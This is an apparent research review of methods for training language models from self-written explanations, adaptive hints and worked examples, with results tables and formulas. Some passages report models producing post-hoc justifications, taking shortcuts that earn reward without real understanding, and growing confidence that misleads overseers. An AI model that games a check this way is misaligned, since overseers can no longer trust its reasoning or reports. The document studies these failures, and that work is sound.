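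Zhou and colleagues also prove that seeing the answer helps on average if the model then favours each line of reasoning in proportion to how well that reasoning predicts the answer. In this example, the model would choose the better reasoning 80% of the time, and the reasoning it chose would lead to the right answer 34% of the time.

A real model that sees the answer might write "x must be 7, because 7 is the solution". This explanation meets the second condition because it makes the correct answer almost certain, but it teaches the model nothing about equations. This loophole is an inference from the definition, though Zelikman and colleagues found a similar failure in GPT-J, which sometimes asserted that an option had the required property without saying why.

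### Why an unlikely solution changes little

The argument for the first condition is easiest to follow with one question that has only one correct response. If the model writes that response with probability p, its success rate J is also p.

Training on the response changes the model's settings θ in the direction that raises log p fastest. Mathematicians call this direction the gradient, written ∇log p. If α is the size of the step, then

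$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha \nabla \log p$$

For a small step, the change in J is roughly the gradient of J multiplied by the change in θ. Since J = p, and calculus gives ∇p = p∇log p, the result is

$$\Delta J \approx \alpha\, p\, \lVert \nabla \log p \rVert^{2}$$

The last factor is the squared length of the gradient. If α times this factor is 0.1, the probability of a response that starts at 20% rises to 22%, while one that starts at 0.02% rises to 0.022%. Both grow by a tenth, but only the first increase noticeably changes how often the model is right.

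The full argument covers many questions and many correct responses, so it has extra terms for how training on one response changes the probability of the others. Zhou and colleagues assume these terms are negligible because a model has billions of parameters, so the gradients for two unrelated responses should be nearly perpendicular.

This assumption is hard to accept in full. If training on one problem had no effect on others, it could never improve a model's score on new problems, and the paper measures success by that score. The formal result that supports the assumption is also weaker than the text suggests. Zhou and colleagues say the extra terms fall as a sample becomes less likely, but in their formula each term rises, and not generally towards zero.

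The argument also covers only one small training step. If each step multiplies a response's probability by 1.1, that probability rises from 0.1% to 10% after about 48 steps. An unlikely expert solution can therefore become likely with enough training, though the model may learn to recite it without learning to solve similar problems.

A more probable sample isn't always better. In a toy model with one right response and one wrong one, the gain from a training step is proportional to p(1 − p)², where p is the probability that the model gives the right response. The gain is greatest when p is one third and almost disappears when p is close to 0 or 1. Mismatched demonstrations could therefore fail because the model would almost never write them, and redundant ones because it already does. This explanation is an inference from the formula and doesn't assume a limit on working memory.

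### How the explanations enter training

Zhou and colleagues tested the idea with two training methods. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same question, one preferred (y⁺) and one rejected (y⁻). For each pair, training tries to make this quantity small:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^{+} \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{+} \mid q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^{-} \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{-} \mid q)}\right)$$

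Here π_ref is a fixed copy of the model from before training, β sets the weight of the comparison, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. ExPO uses the model's explanation as the preferred response and its ordinary attempt as the rejected one.

Expert solutions can make the loss misleadingly small. Suppose training raises the probability of a long expert solution from 10⁻⁶⁰ to 10⁻⁴⁰ and leaves that of the rejected response unchanged. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.01, but in practice the model would still never write the solution. Zhou and colleagues observed the loss quickly approaching zero while test scores barely improved.

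They also compared writing all the explanations before training (offline) with rewriting them as the model changed (online). Both models in the table have about 3 billion parameters. The scores are pass@4 percentages on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on GSM8K, the grade-school problems that Zelikman and colleagues used.

| Model and version | MATH, own explanations | MATH, expert solutions | GSM8K, own explanations | GSM8K, expert solutions |
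|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2, offline | 45.7 | 38.7 | 71.2 | 63.7 |
| LLaMA-3.2, online | 50.2 | 53.6 | 81.5 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5, offline | 54.3 | 43.7 | 80.1 | 69.6 |
| Qwen2.5, online | 60.4 | 49.3 | 85.4 | 76.3 |

According to the caption to these results, the explanations "consistently outperformed" expert solutions, but expert solutions scored higher in one of the eight published comparisons, by 53.6 to 50.2. MATH has 5,000 test questions, so the choice of questions can't explain a gap that large. Someone may have swapped the two numbers, which would make the caption true, but they appear in the same order in two tables, and nothing else in the paper shows whether they were swapped.

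The other method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), is the kind of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used for R1. One term in its formula rewards the better attempts, and another keeps the model close to its starting point. When every attempt fails, only the second term still affects training. ExPO adds a third term, which rewards the model for giving a high probability to its own explanation when it sees only the question. Leaving the answer out of the prompt keeps the model from learning to depend on it. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* removes its written guidance from the prompt for the same reason.

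The extra term needs a small weight. Zhou and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.04 and found that a weight of 0.5 lowered performance, probably because the model copied the flaws in its explanations.

### Gains on the hardest problems

MATH sorts its problems into five levels of difficulty. The table shows the share of problems that Qwen2.5-3B solved in four attempts after each kind of training, and the share that the untrained model solved in 128 attempts.

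| Training | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with own explanations | 96% | 91% | 86% | 76% | 23% |
| GRPO with expert solutions | 95% | 89% | 83% | 65% | 12% |
| GRPO alone | 91% | 84% | 77% | 39% | 2% |
| No training, 128 attempts | 97% | 93% | 80% | 42% | 9% |

On the easiest problems, the source of the reasoning hardly mattered. On the hardest, the model solved 23% with its own explanations, 12% with expert solutions and 2% with reinforcement learning alone. With its own explanations, it also solved more of the hardest problems in four attempts than the untrained model did in 128, so the explanations seem to have done more than make existing skills reliable.

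Expert solutions beat plain reinforcement learning at every level but were less useful than explanations in the model's own style, as one would expect of mismatched demonstrations.

The advantage was smaller in larger models. Across all five difficulty levels, Qwen2.5-3B solved 68.7% of the problems when trained on its own explanations and 61.9% when trained on expert solutions. The 7-billion-parameter version solved 83.2% and 79.8%, and plain reinforcement learning brought it to 78.1%. This fits the prediction that guidance matters less as a learner's success rate rises. But Zhou and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters in the largest models, which may have reduced the differences. They also don't report the larger model's results by difficulty, so its own explanations may still have helped a lot on the problems it found hardest.

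### Whether explaining does the work

ExPO doesn't control for the content of the explanations. Its gains might come from reasons that help the model understand the problem, or just from more training on text in the model's own style. Filtering can't be responsible, because the paper describes no step that discards bad explanations. Extra text is also unlikely to be the whole cause, since the expert solutions were extra text too and helped less.

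The explanations weren't always sound. One problem describes a box with three cards that are black on both sides, two that are red on both sides, and one with a side of each colour. Someone draws a card and sees a red side, and the model must find the chance that the other side is red. Four of the five red sides are on the all-red cards, so the answer is 4/5.

The model's explanation counted the red sides correctly to get 4/5. But it also gave the box "a total of 6 sides", when six cards have 12, and put the chance of seeing red at 5/6 instead of 5/12. A human student could benefit from the correct part of this explanation and still pick up a false belief from the rest, and the same may be true of a model.

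It's also possible that the reasons don't need to be correct. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) cites work by Stechly and colleagues showing that the text a model writes before its answer doesn't have to be meaningful. To find out how much the reasons contribute, developers could train a copy of the model on its explanations of unrelated problems.

Two older experiments on different kinds of system included controls of this sort. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, trained agents in a simulated room to pick the odd one out of four objects, such as the only green one. Some agents also had to predict a sentence, supplied by the environment, explaining why a choice was right or wrong. These agents succeeded more than 90% of the time, while agents trained without explanations did little better than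 chance in the three-dimensional version.

The agents didn't benefit from explanations taken at random from other rooms, or from reading explanations without having to predict them. Training them to reconstruct the whole scene, which involves more information, couldn't replace explanations either. The benefit therefore depended on the explanations being relevant and on the agents having to produce them. But the program that ran the room had written the explanations, so the agents were learning to reproduce reasons they hadn't come up with themselves.

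The systems in *Learning by Self-Explaining* produced their own explanations. In one of them, an image classifier highlights the pixels behind each decision, and a second network, the critic, tries to identify the image from the highlighted pixels alone. Training then rewards the classifier for explanations that the critic can use. With 3,000 images of handwritten digits, this raised accuracy from 93.8% to 94.3%. When the researchers replaced the critic with one that guessed at random, accuracy fell to 93.1%, so the extra training alone didn't help.

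The benefit depended on whether an explanation could express the right distinction. In another experiment, each digit had its own colour during training but a random colour at test time. The explanations highlighted pixels, which can't show whether the classifier is using a digit's colour or its shape. Even when the explanation stage used images without the misleading colours, accuracy fell from 87% to 46%. These explanations are heat maps rather than chains of reasoning, so the result is only a loose parallel to the harm explaining can do to students.

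### Explaining an expert's moves

The most direct test of which explanations help comes from games. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LeAct*, used programs that calculate near-perfect poker strategies but can't explain them. They gave the model they were training, Qwen3-8B, a poker situation and a rough description of the best strategy, such as "fold often; call sometimes; raise never", and had it write eight explanations of why that strategy was best.

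Yang and colleagues then gave each explanation z a score:

$$\Delta = \log p(y \mid x, z) - \log p(y \mid x)$$

x is the situation and y is the expert's action. The score is positive if reading the explanation makes the model more likely to choose that action by itself. For example, an explanation that raises the probability from 20% to 60% scores about 1.1. In effect, this turns Zhou and colleagues' second condition into a filter. The model trained on the two best explanations for each situation, followed by the expert's strategy.

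Two copies served as comparisons. One imitated the expert's strategy without any reasoning. The other practised by making eight attempts per situation and training on the two closest to the expert's strategy. The table shows how much a perfect opponent could win against each copy, so lower is better and zero means the copy is unbeatable.

| Game | Situations | Imitation | Practice | Explanation |
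|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker, small | 4,032 | 0.003 | 0.087 | 0.016 |
| Leduc poker, medium | 47,040 | 0.024 | 0.319 | 0.037 |
| Leduc poker, large | 79,872 | 0.498 | 0.501 | 0.092 |
| Liar's Dice | 24,576 | 0.018 | 0.156 | 0.002 |

Imitation worked best in the small game, where the model could memorise the expert's strategy, and slightly better than explaining in the medium one. Explaining was clearly best in the largest game. It also generalised better. When the researchers trained the copies on some card ranks and tested them on others, the explaining copy stayed much closer to the expert's strategy than either of the others.

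Choosing explanations by their score worked better than choosing them at random, so the gain didn't come only from having more text to train on. The comparison doesn't measure what unselected explanations add.

In LeAct, Qwen3-8B had too little knowledge of the games to begin explaining them, so Yang and colleagues first trained both the explaining and the practising copies on reasoning from a much stronger model. This is further evidence that a learner needs some relevant knowledge before explaining can help.

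### When seeing the answer makes reasoning worse

*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models did worse after training on reasoning written with the answer in view than on reasoning written without it. This is the opposite of ExPO's result.

The paper attributes the damage to training on reasoning that starts from the answer. Models trained this way stated the correct answer within the first fifth of their reasoning 45–49% of the time, compared with about 36% for the others. Although the explanations they learned from were short, they wrote more on new problems without reaching a conclusion. A student who has only practiced justifying answers they were given might struggle in the same way.

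*Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found that telling models to ignore the answer led them to leak more information about it. The problem was reduced when the model first planned the structure of its reasoning, without the specific content of the answer. In *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (2026), a model rewrites complete expert solutions in its own style, with added training that discourages it from bending its reasoning to reach the known result.

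The two findings may be compatible. In the experiments where seeing the answer was harmful, the alternative was to train on reasoning that a model had produced without seeing it. On ExPO's hardest problems, the model had almost no successful reasoning of its own to learn from. If this explains the difference, developers should show the model the answer only after it has failed, as Zelikman and colleagues did. No experiment described here tests this explanation.

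A correct final answer is also a weak check on reasoning when guessing is easy. Zelikman and colleagues warn that yes-or-no questions produce many poor explanations, because half of all guesses are right. Oversight often involves such a question, namely whether to accept a piece of work. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on AI-written reasoning that reached the correct verdict about research ideas, and found a negligible gain. Reinforcement learning then raised the model's accuracy to about 71%.

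*EpiCaR* (2026) reports that STaR, which trains a model on its own reasoning, often makes the model's confidence a poorer guide to whether it is right. An overseer who relies on that confidence to decide what to check could then miss more errors.

### How well the first prediction holds

The first prediction was that explaining correct material helps learners who know enough to explain it, but that the benefit is smaller when compared with an equal amount of extra practice. The first half holds up fairly well for small models on mathematics and games. Explanations helped in STaR, ExPO and LeAct, and the two cases in which a model knew too little fit the requirement that learners know enough. The main evidence against the first half is the harm from reasoning that starts from the answer.

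The second half is open to the same objection about study time that complicates the human experiments. Writing explanations takes computation that plain reinforcement learning could have used for more attempts, and ExPO doesn't compare the two. More attempts might not have helped much on the hardest problems, where the untrained model solved only 9% even with 128 attempts.

LeAct comes closest to a fair test, because explaining and practising used about the same amount of computation. Explaining did far better in every game in the table, which counts against the prediction that practice would close most of the gap. However, the explaining copy of the model trained on the expert's exact strategy, while the practising copy trained on its own best attempts. In a much larger poker game, where both trained on the expert's strategy, the explaining copy still did better, but it also had twice as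 many training examples per round because it practised writing explanations as well as using them.

### What the model still needs from experts

These methods still need the expert's answers, though not the expert's reasoning. Every problem in ExPO's training set came with a correct final answer, and every situation in LeAct came with a near-perfect strategy. In the medium poker game, Yang and colleagues kept the explanations but trained the model on its own choice of action instead of the expert's. This raised its losses to a perfect opponent from 0.16 to 1.06.

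Correct answers are often easier to get than full solutions, so training a model on its own explanations saves work. The model also isn't limited to the way its teachers reason. But this method still needs a source of correct answers, and learning without them is a separate problem.

Even when the correct answer is known, it may contain too little information to help a model explain it. A student who knows that the solution to an equation is x = 7 can aim each step at that value. A test suite provides no such target in advance, and for a theorem, the "answer" may be only that the statement is true, which is little help in finding a proof.

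## Giving a model worked examples and hints, then withdrawing them

Developers can also help a model while it practises and take the help away later. Help matters most on problems that the model almost never solves, because in reinforcement learning a group of attempts teaches the model something only if some succeed and others fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a mixed result in a group of G attempts is

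$$u(p) = 1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$$

Here (1 − p)^G is the chance that every attempt fails, and p^G is the chance that every attempt succeeds. With groups of eight, the chance of a mixed result is about 8% when the model succeeds 1% of the time, 99% when it succeeds half the time, and 8% when it succeeds 99% of the time. A hint that raises the success rate from 1% to 50% therefore makes a group about 13 times as likely to give the model something to learn from, while a hint that raises it from 1% to 99% leaves that likelihood unchanged.

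Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoScaffold*, also consider the variance of rewards within a group, which is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. Help that raises the success rate from 30% to 60% raises p(1 − p) from 0.21 to 0.24, but help that raises the rate to 80% lowers p(1 − p) to 0.16. Once a model succeeds half the time without help, any help that raises the rate further reduces the variance and leaves the model less to learn from.

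This may be another cause of something like expertise reversal in models, though that is an inference. The mathematics covers only what a model learns while it has the help. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover whether the learning carries over to unaided work.

### Problems that practice alone did not teach

Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Regime Changes Expose Formula Misuse in Large Language Models*, studied the low end of the formula. They collected about 70 topics, mostly in atmospheric physics, in which a standard formula stops working under certain conditions. For example, the warming effect of extra carbon dioxide is roughly proportional to small increases in its concentration, but not to large ones. For a doubling, the proportional formula gives 5.35 watts per square metre, while the correct figure is 3.71.

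Each topic had problems for which the standard formula holds and almost identical ones for which it fails. Before training, Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, made 1,280 attempts at the second kind for each topic. It failed every attempt on 14 topics, and 13 of those remained unlearned however the researchers set the rewards. Reinforcement learning taught it 6 of the 32 topics on which fewer than 0.5% of its attempts had succeeded, and all 10 of those on which more than 10% had. (A topic counts as learned if the model ends up solving at least half of the problems for which the standard formula fails.)

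The researchers picked eight topics the model hadn't learned and trained it on them for another 200 steps, but it still learned none of them. On seven of the eight, none of the model's attempts, about 8,500 per topic, earned a reward.

They then ran an experiment on 17 topics that practice had failed to teach. In each of two training runs, they randomly assigned each topic 0, 1, 2 or 4 worked examples, which made 34 cases. The examples were short programs that Qwen3-8B had written when given the correct formula. The researchers ran each program to check it, then paired it with the original problem, without the formula. The model learned from the examples through supervised fine-tuning, then practised without them.

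The model learned the topic in 16 of the 26 cases with examples and in none of the 8 without. Average accuracy was 61 percentage points higher with examples (95% confidence interval 38.5 to 82.9). Six topics had examples in only one of the two runs. On four of these, accuracy was close to 100% in the run with examples and 0% in the other, and no topic showed the reverse.

Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning after fine-tuning. With one example, accuracy rose from 3.3% after fine-tuning to 55.0% after reinforcement learning. With four examples, it rose from 50.6% to 87.5%. This is consistent with the mixed-group formula, since a model that succeeds 3.3% of the time gets both successes and failures in about 24% of its groups of eight attempts. The example doesn't have to teach the topic by itself if it can produce a few successes for reinforcement learning to build on.

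A replication with another model, Ministral 3 8B, was less conclusive. The model learned 15 of the 18 cases with examples and 2 of the 6 without, and average accuracy differed by 50 points. But the confidence interval ran from −20 to 94, so the result did not meet the standard the researchers had set in advance. Both successes without examples involved the same topic. Fine-tuning on the model's own solutions to other problems had already raised its success rate on that topic from zero to between 0.2% and 1.1%, which was apparently enough for it to learn without examples.

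The form of the help mattered too. After Qwen3-8B was trained on a one-sentence statement of the formula instead of a program, its accuracy rose by only 6.5 points, which could be chance (−9.0 to 20.0), though putting the same kind of sentence in the problem removes most of the difficulty. The model never reproduced the sentence when asked, and the experiment can't show whether it failed to learn the formula or learned it in a form it couldn't use.

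The formula did help when it was given to a teacher model instead of the student. The teacher, a frozen copy of Qwen3-8B, used the formula to guide the student copy token by token, much as in the self-distillation that Shenfeld and colleagues used on medical questions. Accuracy rose from 0% to 70.7% on seven topics that the model had never solved. It stayed at 0% when the teacher was given no formula or one from a different topic.

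Ran and colleagues also looked at what predicts whether the student will learn a topic. Given one topic that the student had learned through plain reinforcement learning and one that it hadn't, the student's earlier success rate identified the learned topic 89% of the time. The teacher's success rate with the formula did so 51% of the time, which is about chance. When the student learned from the teacher instead, the student's earlier rate identified the learned topic 62% of the time and the teacher's rate did so 86% of the time. A learner's success rate without help can show whether it needs help, but its success rate with help better predicts whether the help will work.

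The researchers chose topics on which the model could already use the formula when given it. To be included, each of the 17 topics in the randomised experiment needed at least four correct programs, and each of the seven in the teaching experiment needed a success rate of at least 50% with the formula. The results therefore don't apply to learners like Seufert's least prepared students, who couldn't use the help they received. They also don't show that withdrawing the examples helped, because no copy of the model kept them during practice.

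### Right answers without better judgement

After training with rewards for correct answers, the models were worse at recognising when a standard formula applies. Ran and colleagues tested this by asking them directly. The score was the share of problems for which a model correctly rejected the formula minus the share for which it wrongly rejected it. On the topics each model had learned, the score fell by 9.5 points for Qwen3-8B and 15.2 points for Qwen3.5-9B. It did not change reliably after training with worked examples.

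One possible reason is that the models found a formula that works in both situations. The logarithmic formula for carbon dioxide gives the right answer for a doubling and for a small increase, so a model that always uses it doesn't need to distinguish between the two. Training rewarded correct answers, which this shortcut produces. By contrast, students in the tax-law experiment understood the principles better after explaining them but were worse at the calculations.

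Rewarding the judgement itself did improve it, even on topics outside the training set. The measure of judgement was 25 points higher for Qwen3-8B and 55 points higher for Qwen3.5-9B than with training on answers alone. This suggests testing a model's judgement separately, because better answers don't guarantee that it can tell an overseer when its method is valid, though this is an inference, since no overseers took part.

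### Matching the hint to the learner

Four examples per topic is a fixed amount of help. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* instead adjusts the help for each problem, and draws on research with students to do so. It cites Chi's physics study, Sweller and Cooper's algebra experiments, work on fading, and the assistance dilemma. The method, RGPO, works as follows:

1. The model makes four attempts at a problem without help.
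2. If all four fail, the next round of training adds a hint, consisting of the first part of a reference solution. Each further round of failures makes the hint longer, and each round with at least one success makes it shorter.
3. The model makes four more attempts with the hint, its own failed attempt and that attempt's score in front of it. A program keeps a new attempt only if it scores higher than every unaided one.
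4. The model trains on the attempts that pass, with the hint removed from the prompt.

One training problem asks how many ways there are to use up 12 units of colonists on 11 planets, five of which need two units each and six of which need one. The model first answered 110 because it included the impossible case of choosing eight planets from the six that need one unit. Given a hint about the constraints, it recounted and got the correct answer, 100.

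The rule withdraws help quite early. With four attempts per group, a hint starts to shrink on average once the model can solve the problem by itself about 16% of the time, because at that rate half of all groups include a success.

The paper also estimates how much time hints can save, using a simplified case with one right response and one wrong one. With eight attempts per visit to a problem, the minimum expected wait for plain reinforcement learning is 125 visits if the starting success rate is one in a thousand, and 125,000 if it is one in a million. The same change only about doubles the estimated limit on the time needed with hints. This estimate assumes that a strong enough hint always gives the model a reasonable chance of success, however weak the model is, which can be false, as Seufert's students showed.

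AutoScaffold lets another AI model decide what help to give. Every ten training steps, GPT-5.5 reads records of the student model's attempts, looks for why they failed, and writes strategies for whole types of task. For mathematics, it can also change how much of a reference solution the student sees. It tests each new strategy on held-out tasks before using it in training. The student sees a strategy in at most half of its groups, so it also practises without help.

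The main test was ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. At one point the student kept failing to put two objects in the same place, because after placing the first object it either picked that object up again or never looked for the second. GPT-5.5 wrote a strategy for finding and placing the second object. On cleaning tasks, where the student already did well, GPT-5.5 kept the existing strategy but showed it to the student less often.

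Its instructions suggest withdrawing a strategy once the student succeeds more than half the time without it, a much higher threshold than RGPO's. Neither paper compares thresholds. In one run, GPT-5.5 increased its help for the first 50 steps, withdrew nearly all of it by step 80, and then brought some back for the two-object tasks.

### When the help is partly wrong

A hint can contain mistakes, especially if the person who wrote it is less skilled than the model. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* tests this in a simulation. Each hard problem includes four difficult decisions, each with one right option out of 16, so the chance of guessing all four correctly is one in 65,536.

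The eight types of difficult decision recur across problems. The reference solution always recommends the same wrong option for three of them. It can also reveal the final answer, which lets the model score without making the decisions. The table shows how often the model solved hard problems without help after each kind of training.

| Training | Hard training problems | New hard problems |
|---|---|---|
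| Reinforcement learning without help | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Reinforcement learning plus copying the reference | 18.7% | 12.8% |
| Adjusted hints, keeping every hinted attempt | 18.7% | 12.8% |
| Full hints every time, keeping only checked improvements | 71.2% | 1.0% |
| Adjusted hints, keeping only checked improvements | 99.5% | 99.5% |

A model that copies the reference can solve only problems with none of the three faulty types. If the simulation picks the types independently, about 15% of problems, or (5/8)⁴, meet that condition, which is close to the observed scores. Using hints without checking the results was no better than copying.

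When the full reference was always available, the model learned the answers to many training problems but not how to work them out. On new problems it scored 1%, the same as guessing among the 100 possible answers.

With adjusted hints and a check, the model accepted an average of 7.4 hinted attempts per run. These few were enough because each taught it decisions that come up in other problems. Once it has learned the five types that the reference gets right, it has a 1 in 16 chance of guessing the remaining decision in a problem with one faulty type, so it can learn the rest through ordinary practice.

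This is the clearest evidence in the section that a learner can do better than a flawed teacher, but the simulation makes this easy because, when the model reasons its way to an answer, the check accepts the attempt only if every decision is right. Most checks on real mathematics problems cover only the final answer.

One of the paper's examples shows the difference. The problem asks for the smallest perfect square above 1 whose number of factors is also a perfect square. The answer is 36, which has nine factors. In the hinted attempt, the model correctly explained how to count factors, but it reached 36 through an irrelevant argument about perfect numbers such as 6, which equal the sum of their smaller factors. Students can similarly invent reasons for an answer they already know. The attempt passed the check with full marks, so training on it teaches the bad argument along with the right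 answer.

### Results with language models

RGPO also improved a real model, Qwen2.5-3B. The table shows the model's average scores without hints on four mathematics tests and on three tests of science and general knowledge. LUFFY and CHORD are earlier methods that combine reinforcement learning with training on expert solutions.

| Training | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1 | 28.3 |
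| Reinforcement learning without help | 19.7 | 28.3 |
| LUFFY | 18.6 | 25.3 |
| CHORD | 21.1 | 25.8 |
| RGPO | 26.8 | 32.2 |

LUFFY and CHORD each left the model worse at other subjects than it was before training. RGPO used the same expert material as hints and improved the model's scores both in the subject it was trained on and in other subjects. RGPO needed no more attempts per problem than plain reinforcement learning, but it included additional training on the accepted attempts.

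The worked solution may not have been the most useful part of the help. In a separate test, models learned to make 24 from four numbers. One version of RGPO received traces from a program that solves such puzzles, and another received only comments, for example that its result was 12 too low. The first scored 40.0% and the second 36.7%. All the scores in that comparison are multiples of one-thirtieth, so the test probably had 30 puzzles, which would mean the first version solved one more than the second.

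Hints were less useful for training if the model always had them. On mathematics problems with images, a model that had always trained with full hints scored 95.2% with a correct hint but 33.6% without one. A model trained with RGPO scored 93.8% and 38.4%. The model that had always had hints also did worse when the hint's steps were shuffled, scoring 20.4% compared with 25.5% for the RGPO model.

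In ALFWorld, Zhang and colleagues removed or changed one part of their system at a time. The student was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had no help during the test.

| Training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| AutoScaffold | 93.9% |
| Reinforcement learning without help | 86.7% |
| Strategies shown in every group | 86.0% |
| Strategies based on a fixed sample of failures | 85.3% |
| Strategies used without trying them out first | 79.8% |
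| A fixed set of skills from an earlier project | 78.6% |

With the fixed set of skills, the student scored 8.1 points lower than it did when trained without help. The researchers who wrote the skills did not design them for this student, so the skills may have done harm because they were a poor match from the start rather than because they never changed. A better test of fixed guidance would use GPT-5.5's own strategies from early in training and never update them.

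Zhang and colleagues did something close to this over short periods. At several points between steps 20 and 80, they made three copies of the student. For the next 20 steps, one copy used the latest strategies, one kept the previous ones, and one had no help. The copy with the latest strategies did best every time.

The comparison with unaided training has another problem. Zhang and colleagues calculated AutoScaffold's score as a simple average across the six types of task, but the 86.7% for unaided training comes from an earlier paper and isn't a simple average. A simple average of the earlier paper's results is 84.6%. If every other row in the table is also a simple average, AutoScaffold's advantage grows to 9.3 points, and the fixed skills lowered the student's score by about 6 points instead of 8. Strategies shown in every group would then have helped slightly rather than hurt slightly.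 Either way, showing them all the time lost most of the benefit.

Testing the strategies first made a difference of 14.1 points, more than any other part of GPT-5.5's work. Even a capable teacher with access to the student's records wrote advice that did more harm than good when nobody tested it on the student.

### Copying less as the model improves

*RASFT* applies the same principle to supervised fine-tuning. The model tries a problem several times, and a program finds the share of correct attempts, ζ. The expert's solution then gets the weight

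$$W = W_{\min} + (1 - \zeta)(W_{\max} - W_{\min})$$

The model trains on the expert's solution and on its own correct attempts, which have a fixed weight. Suppose each correct attempt has a weight of 0.5, and the expert's weight falls from 1 to 0.2 as more attempts succeed. If the model fails all three attempts, it trains only on the expert's solution. With one success, the expert's solution makes up about 59% of the total weight, and with three successes it makes up about 12%.

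With this method, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 27.7% on six mathematics tests, compared with 25.5% when the expert's solution and each correct attempt always had equal weight. But equal weighting also reduces the expert's influence as the model improves, because each correct attempt adds another solution. The expert's share is a half with one correct attempt and a quarter with three. The 2.2-point gain therefore comes from reducing the expert's influence faster, and the comparison doesn't measure how much better this is than keeping that influence constant.

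That gain may also be fragile. The average was 29.3% with five attempts per problem and 27.0% with seven, a difference as large as the gain itself, and there is no obvious reason for it.

Most of *RASFT*'s improvement over ordinary fine-tuning comes from DFT, the earlier method it builds on, rather than from its use of success rates. Ordinary fine-tuning on the expert solutions scored 13.5%, while DFT alone scored 24.2%. DFT multiplies each token's contribution to the training loss by the probability the model gives that token. A token with a probability of 0.01 then adds less to the loss (0.046) than one with a probability of 0.5 (0.35), so the model no longer changes most where the expert differs most from it. Without DFT, changing the expert's weight and adding the model's own attempts raised the score only from 13.5% to 14.4%.

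The sizes of the two gains suggest that, for this model, the main problem with the demonstrations was a mismatch in form, which mattered more than redundancy.

In mathematics, the method's advantage over the best alternative also shrank, from 2.7 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.3 at 7 billion. But in programming it grew, from 0.4 points at 3 billion parameters to 1.4 at 7 billion. On very easy problems, the method saves computation by skipping the model's own attempts and training only on the expert's solution, though research on students would support doing the opposite.

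### How well the second prediction holds

The second prediction is that demonstrations help less, and can even hinder, as a learner's success rate rises. It was least certain for problems the learner never solves. The physics experiment largely settles that case for one small model, which can learn an otherwise unlearnable topic from a few worked examples if it can use the formula in them.

Reasonable evidence suggests that help becomes less valuable as a model's success rate rises. In ALFWorld, AutoScaffold added between 15 and 20 points on the three task types where unaided training had done worst, and between −1 and 6 points on the other three. In ExPO, expert solutions added 26 points on fairly hard problems and 4 on the easiest. Some of this decline is unavoidable, because a model that already solves 91% of problems can gain at most nine points.

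The most striking evidence that expert solutions can harm stronger models comes from comparing two papers. *RASFT* reports that ordinary fine-tuning on expert solutions raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 10.7% to 13.5% on six tests. Zhang and colleagues reproduce results on the same tests for a much stronger model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Fine-tuning lowered its score from 65.8% to 41.5%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 68.7%. This looks like expertise reversal, but the two experiments used different models, training data and test settings. The stronger model's score may also have dropped because the form of the solutions suited it badly, rather than because of its skill.

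The experiments with constant hints are weaker evidence than they seem. They show that a model can come to depend on help if it rarely or never works alone. That is a good reason to withdraw help eventually, but it would apply equally to weak and strong models.

A direct test would extend the physics experiment by taking topics on which a model succeeds 0%, 10%, 50% and 90% of the time, and randomly assigning each topic either worked examples or an equal amount of extra practice.

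These researchers trained only small models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, using teachers that had more knowledge than the models did. Leading reasoning models already score 97% to 99% on a related set of physics problems. Only the simulation used a reference worse than the learner's eventual performance, and the learner surpassed it only because a reliable check rejected its mistakes. RGPO and RASFT also need such a check to measure the success rate that determines how much help to give.

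## Learning when no one can supply the correct answer

Answer-conditioned explanation, as in ExPO, needs the correct answer. A model more skilled than any person will face tasks for which nobody has one, but on some of these tasks its answers can still be checked. For example, a proof checker could verify a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which no mathematician has been able to prove. The Countdown puzzle is a small-scale example, since finding a solution takes some searching but anyone can check one. On tasks like these, a model can keep learning from practice after it surpasses people, because the check stays reliable as the model improves.

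Other tasks have no reliable check. A research plan may take years to carry out, and a good plan can still fail through bad luck. Baig, Joren and Benton (*TASTE*, 2026) note that work on reducing AI risks often involves forecasting what future systems will do, so nobody can check the forecasts yet.

Experiments on learning without answers rarely use tasks that have no answer key, because the researchers could not score the results. Most take a task with a key, hide the key from the learner and use it only for marking. We can therefore only infer that their results apply to tasks without a key.

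### A weak teacher and a strong student

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study that OpenAI first released in 2023, used a weak model as a stand-in for a human teacher. The experiment had three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct answers, then have it label new questions. A label is just an answer, such as "true", without any reasoning.
2. Fine-tune a much larger model, the student, on the small model's labels, including the wrong ones.
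3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done.

The third step gives a ceiling for the student. The researchers then calculated how much of the gap between teacher and ceiling the student had closed, which they call the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

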